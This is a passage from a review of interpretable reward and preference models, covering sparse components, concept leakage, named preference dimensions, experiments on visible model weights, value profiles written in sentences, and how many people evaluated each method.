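In the first comparison, the model built for reading contributions predicted 68.6% of people's preferences, and the model built for reading weights predicted 70.4%. The gap in agreement between these two models comes partly from their training. Comparing contributions and weights on a single model is a fairer measure of what contributions add, and there the gap is about half as large.

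Even that gap is partly a result of arithmetic, because each component's contribution is included in the total, and a large contribution tends to pull the total in its direction. High agreement can also mean that the components are alike. When the researchers trained a model without any pressure for its components to differ, agreement rose to 99.8%, and removing a component changed only 0.02% of decisions.

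The removal results are less favourable to the method. On the same model, the examples chosen by weight did slightly better. Even on the examples where a component contributed most, the model usually reached the same decision without it, presumably because other components favoured the same answer.

Five people also rated each method's top ten examples for five components, judging how well the examples belonged together and how well the description fitted them. Examples chosen by contribution received the highest ratings on both. This is encouraging, but five raters and five components are too few to show much about readers in general.

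Wang and colleagues caution that their method can't guarantee that the components match clean or meaningful preferences, and that their measures can't show that a description is complete. For example, in their list for a model trained on a broader dataset, three of the 20 components have the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". A reader who wants formatting to count for less can't tell which of the three weights to lower.

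### The cost of sparse, distinct components

Two months earlier, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by making components easier to describe. They compared ordinary models with "sparse" ones, which have the same structure but are trained with three extra penalties. These penalize a model for spreading the weight over many components for a single prompt, relying on the same few components for every prompt, or having components that respond similarly to the same pairs of answers.

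One test used prompts from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) without giving the model the category labels. The researchers assigned each component to a category and looked at the 50 prompts on which it had the most weight. In the sparse model, 84.8% of these prompts belonged to the component's category, compared with 60.8% in the ordinary model. The sparse components were also better than average at judging answers in their own category, while the ordinary ones were not.

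| Measure | Ordinary components | Sparse components |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the four categories | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy on broader preference data | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy on new criteria, after adjusting the weights | 53.5% | 72.1% |
| Improvement from adjusting the weights | 9.6 points | 25.8 points |

The penalties reduced accuracy on preferences in general by one to three points. On the four categories, most of the loss came from academic and professional questions. The components could score the answers to these questions correctly, but the gating network often didn't give the best component the most weight.

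The last two rows concern seven criteria, such as humour and scientific rigour. For each criterion, the researchers kept the components fixed and used 50 examples to adjust the weights. This can improve the ordinary model only slightly because its components behave alike. If every component ranks two answers the same way, no set of weights can reverse the ranking.

When the researchers trained the models on a different dataset, an ordinary ensemble of 20 reward models ended up slightly more accurate than the sparse model (80.0% against 79.2%), although the sparse model improved more. With five simulated users, adjusting the weights raised the sparse model's accuracy by 2.5 points to 94.1% and lowered the ordinary model's by 0.7 points to 92.7%.

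A further experiment came close to testing whether people can correct the weights. The researchers linked each criterion to the component with the most weight on prompts that mentioned it, then removed the criterion from the prompts and raised that component's weight. When the linked component had all the weight, the sparse model corrected more than 60% of the choices it had got wrong, and few of its right choices became wrong. But raising the weight of a randomly chosen component also changed many choices, so only part of the effect came from linking the right component to each criterion.

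People might still struggle to make such corrections themselves. When the researchers adjusted the weights to favour innovative answers, the weight that increased most was for a component described as covering questions with a factual error, a fallacy or an absurd premise. Wang and colleagues consider such links plausible, but few people who wanted more innovative answers would think of raising that weight. Five annotators found the sparse model's groups of prompts significantly more coherent than those of the other models, but its descriptions were not significantly better.

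### Concept leakage

Some models start with named objectives and train a score for each. A score can then pick up information that its name doesn't cover, a problem known as concept leakage. A likely example is the comfort score for Swiss train travellers, which may have included price and travel time. ArmoRM provides clearer evidence, since most of its 19 scores tended to rise with answer length.

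Leakage can occur even if every label is correct. Suppose people mark which of two answers is more honest. In one pair the more honest answer is also polite, and in another it is rude. A model could score the more honest answer 2.0 higher in the first pair and 0.1 higher in the second. Both rankings would match the labels, so the model's accuracy on honesty would be perfect. But with a weight of 0.5, honesty would add 1.0 to the polite answer's lead and only 0.05 to the rude one's. The honesty score therefore also rewards politeness, and raising its weight will produce politer answers as well as more honest ones.

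This kind of leakage could occur in Laguna and colleagues' reward model. The model learns its ten concepts from labels that record only which answer is better on each concept, and it learns people's overall preferences at the same time, with equal emphasis on both. The overall preferences can therefore affect the size of the gaps between concept scores. Laguna and colleagues don't test for this kind of leakage, so their results don't show whether it happened.

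Their results do show that predicting preferences well is a poor check on whether the concept scores match their names. When they collected the concept labels expected to be most informative, the concept scores became accurate much faster than when they chose labels at random. The model's accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same, so a developer could not have told from that accuracy alone which model had the better concepts.

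They also found that the concepts were strongly correlated in language models that had probably seen the dataset. They call this exposure "information leakage", which is a different problem. Extra concept labels did not improve these models' performance. Correlated concepts are hard to tell apart for the same reason as fuel and time on the Shanghai roads, so a reader shouldn't put much trust in the exact weight on each.

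The most direct test is to change one quality of an answer at a time. If someone makes an answer ruder but equally honest, its honesty score should stay the same. Developers can also finalize the concept scores before fitting any overall preferences. This removes this route for leakage but can make the model less accurate, as with the train travellers.

### Weights to words

People's choices often don't reveal which difference between the options mattered to them. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably prefers small classes and not names that come early in the alphabet, but a statistical model has no reason to assume so. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use a language model's knowledge of plausible reasons to narrow down the possibilities. Their method turns each option into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its text,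 and then looks for a few named dimensions:

1. A language model reads 100 pairs of options and lists five reasons why someone might choose each option over the other.
2. It groups the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into ten or fifteen dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
3. It compares many pairs of options on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its verdicts into scores.
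4. For each dimension, the program finds the weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts these scores.

The ten dimensions include moral integrity, privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth, action and humour for films. The program then has to learn only ten weights from a person's choices, instead of 4,096. A weight can be negative, for example the weight on action for someone who avoids action films.

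People can also correct the program as it learns. After each choice, it shows three inferences, such as "You value Tradition Adherence", and the person can edit them. The program averages the edited inferences into a list of weights, θ̄. It then looks for the final weights θ that minimise

(error in predicting the choices) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The second term keeps the weights small and the third pulls them towards the person's edits, more strongly if μ is larger.

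Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method in two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone practised on five examples and then made 20 choices. One group only made choices, another could confirm or remove each inference, and a third could move each inference along a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the model's accuracy on choices it had not been trained on.

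| Step | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Edits that confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Edits on the five-level scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The first row compares the named dimensions with ten arbitrary directions in the same embedding, which is an easy standard to beat. The researchers also compared them with a stronger alternative, the ten unnamed directions along which the options vary most. The named dimensions predicted choices better on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using them did not reduce accuracy compared with this alternative.

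The gains from edits are less certain because they depend on μ and the other settings, which the researchers chose after the experiment by checking which worked best on other participants. With the settings the program used during the experiment, edits added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was statistically significant. Edits helped most after the first few choices, when the program had little other information.

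Participants who had made edits then compared two profiles of their preferences, one based on their edits and one that ignored them. On average, every group preferred the edited profile. Participants also rated the predictions based on their edits as more accurate. The film group that could only confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the edited profile, even though its edits had not made the model more accurate. People may have liked the profile because it repeated what they had just told the program. Their approval is evidence that they recognised themselves in the description, but not that it predicts what they will choose.

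Participants in the experiments corrected what the program inferred from a single choice, not their final weights, so the results don't show whether raising the weight on tradition, for example, would have the effect they expected. The method may also suit some subjects better than others. The ten dimensions capture about 15% of the variation among dilemmas or films. For answers from language models, fifteen dimensions capture only 6%, and they overlap much more. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the method on language model answers with people.

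### Do visible weights help people spot mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people notice when it goes wrong. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the model's prediction. The first three experiments also varied whether the model appeared to use two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, except for one unusual apartment on which the two-feature and eight-feature models disagreed.

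People who saw a two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict, so a short list of weights passes one test of readability. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of a longer model guessed worse than any other group. The eight-feature model also gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, because that number overlaps with the number of bedrooms. The researchers suspect this may have confused people or looked like an error.

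Seeing the weights did not improve people's own estimates. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the simple model with its weights followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without them, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

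| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first made their own estimate | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Worse without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the first two experiments, people also had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who could see the weights guessed accurately, which may have anchored them on a price that was too high. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation.

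The experiments used apartment prices, and people may check a model of their own priorities more carefully. But any weighted sum, including one that describes values, can be wrong when the effect of one feature depends on another. The results suggest that it would help to ask people for their own judgement before showing them the weights, and to flag unusual cases.

The researchers designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the model's weights how much an extra bathroom added to the predicted price. The weights were useful to someone who was searching for errors and had time to do it, so the findings don't suggest hiding the weights from everyone.

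### Describing values in sentences

A readable description of a person's values can also be written in plain language instead of numbers, as in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). One language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short profile of the values that would explain them. Another reads the profile and predicts how the person will rate new items, for example whether they will judge a comment toxic or an act wrong.

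Sorensen and colleagues measure a profile's usefulness by how much it improves the predicted probability of the person's actual ratings. On four large datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the improvement from giving the second model the past ratings themselves. The past ratings therefore predict better, but nobody can tell a person's values from a list of ratings. Profiles predicted better than demographic information such as age and gender, except in a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was very informative.

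A few profiles may be enough for some populations. On toxicity and American opinions, giving each person the best-fitting of eight profiles worked about as well as giving each person their own. It worked less well on hate speech and moral judgements, either because people's values vary more on those topics or because the method failed to find the right groups.

Sentences can include conditions and reasons that a weight leaves out. A driver might write, "I'll take a slower road to save fuel because of the climate, but not when I'm late." A list of weights would need a separate entry for being late and would still leave out the driver's reason, the climate. Many of the rules people gave for choosing between kidney patients are also easier to write as sentences than as weights.

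Unlike the sentence, a rate of five minutes per litre specifies how much slower the road may be, so a reader can work out exactly what would change at six minutes. If the driver changes "slower" to "much slower", the effect depends on how the language model interprets the phrase. Sorensen and colleagues report that predictions do change in line with the meaning of the profiles, but this is weaker than the guarantee a weighted sum provides.

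Profiles are faithful in a limited sense. The second model receives no other information about the person, so if it predicts different ratings for two people, the difference must come from their profiles. But the model has nine billion parameters, and no reader can follow how it gets from a sentence to a rating. Anyone can repeat the last step of the calculation when it uses weights and scores.

A model could combine the two formats, using sentences to define each value and when it applies, and numbers to give the rates of exchange between values. Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments use a simple version of this, in which each named dimension has a written description and a weight.

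### How many people did the checking?

| Study | People who judged the model | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800, including control groups | Predicted the model's output and corrected its mistakes |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | 899, of whom about two thirds made edits | Edited inferences, compared profiles and rated predictions |
| *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* | 5 | Rated groups of prompts and their descriptions |
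| *Beyond Routing Weights* | 5 | Rated groups of answers and their descriptions |
| Laguna and colleagues | None | GPT-4o supplied the concept labels |
| Sorensen and colleagues | None | People's ratings served as data, and evaluation by people is left to future work |

Neither of the two large studies tested whether people can predict the choices of a model of their own values. Participants in the apartment experiments had to predict a model's output, but the model had nothing to do with their values. In the dilemma and film experiments, participants saw descriptions of their own preferences but never had to predict what the model would choose.

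A future experiment could combine these tasks by showing people a weighted description of their own values and asking them to predict the system's choices in new cases, including unusual ones. The participants would then change one weight and predict again. A control group would do the same without seeing the weights. If both groups predicted equally well, the weights would have failed as an explanation, even if people liked the description.
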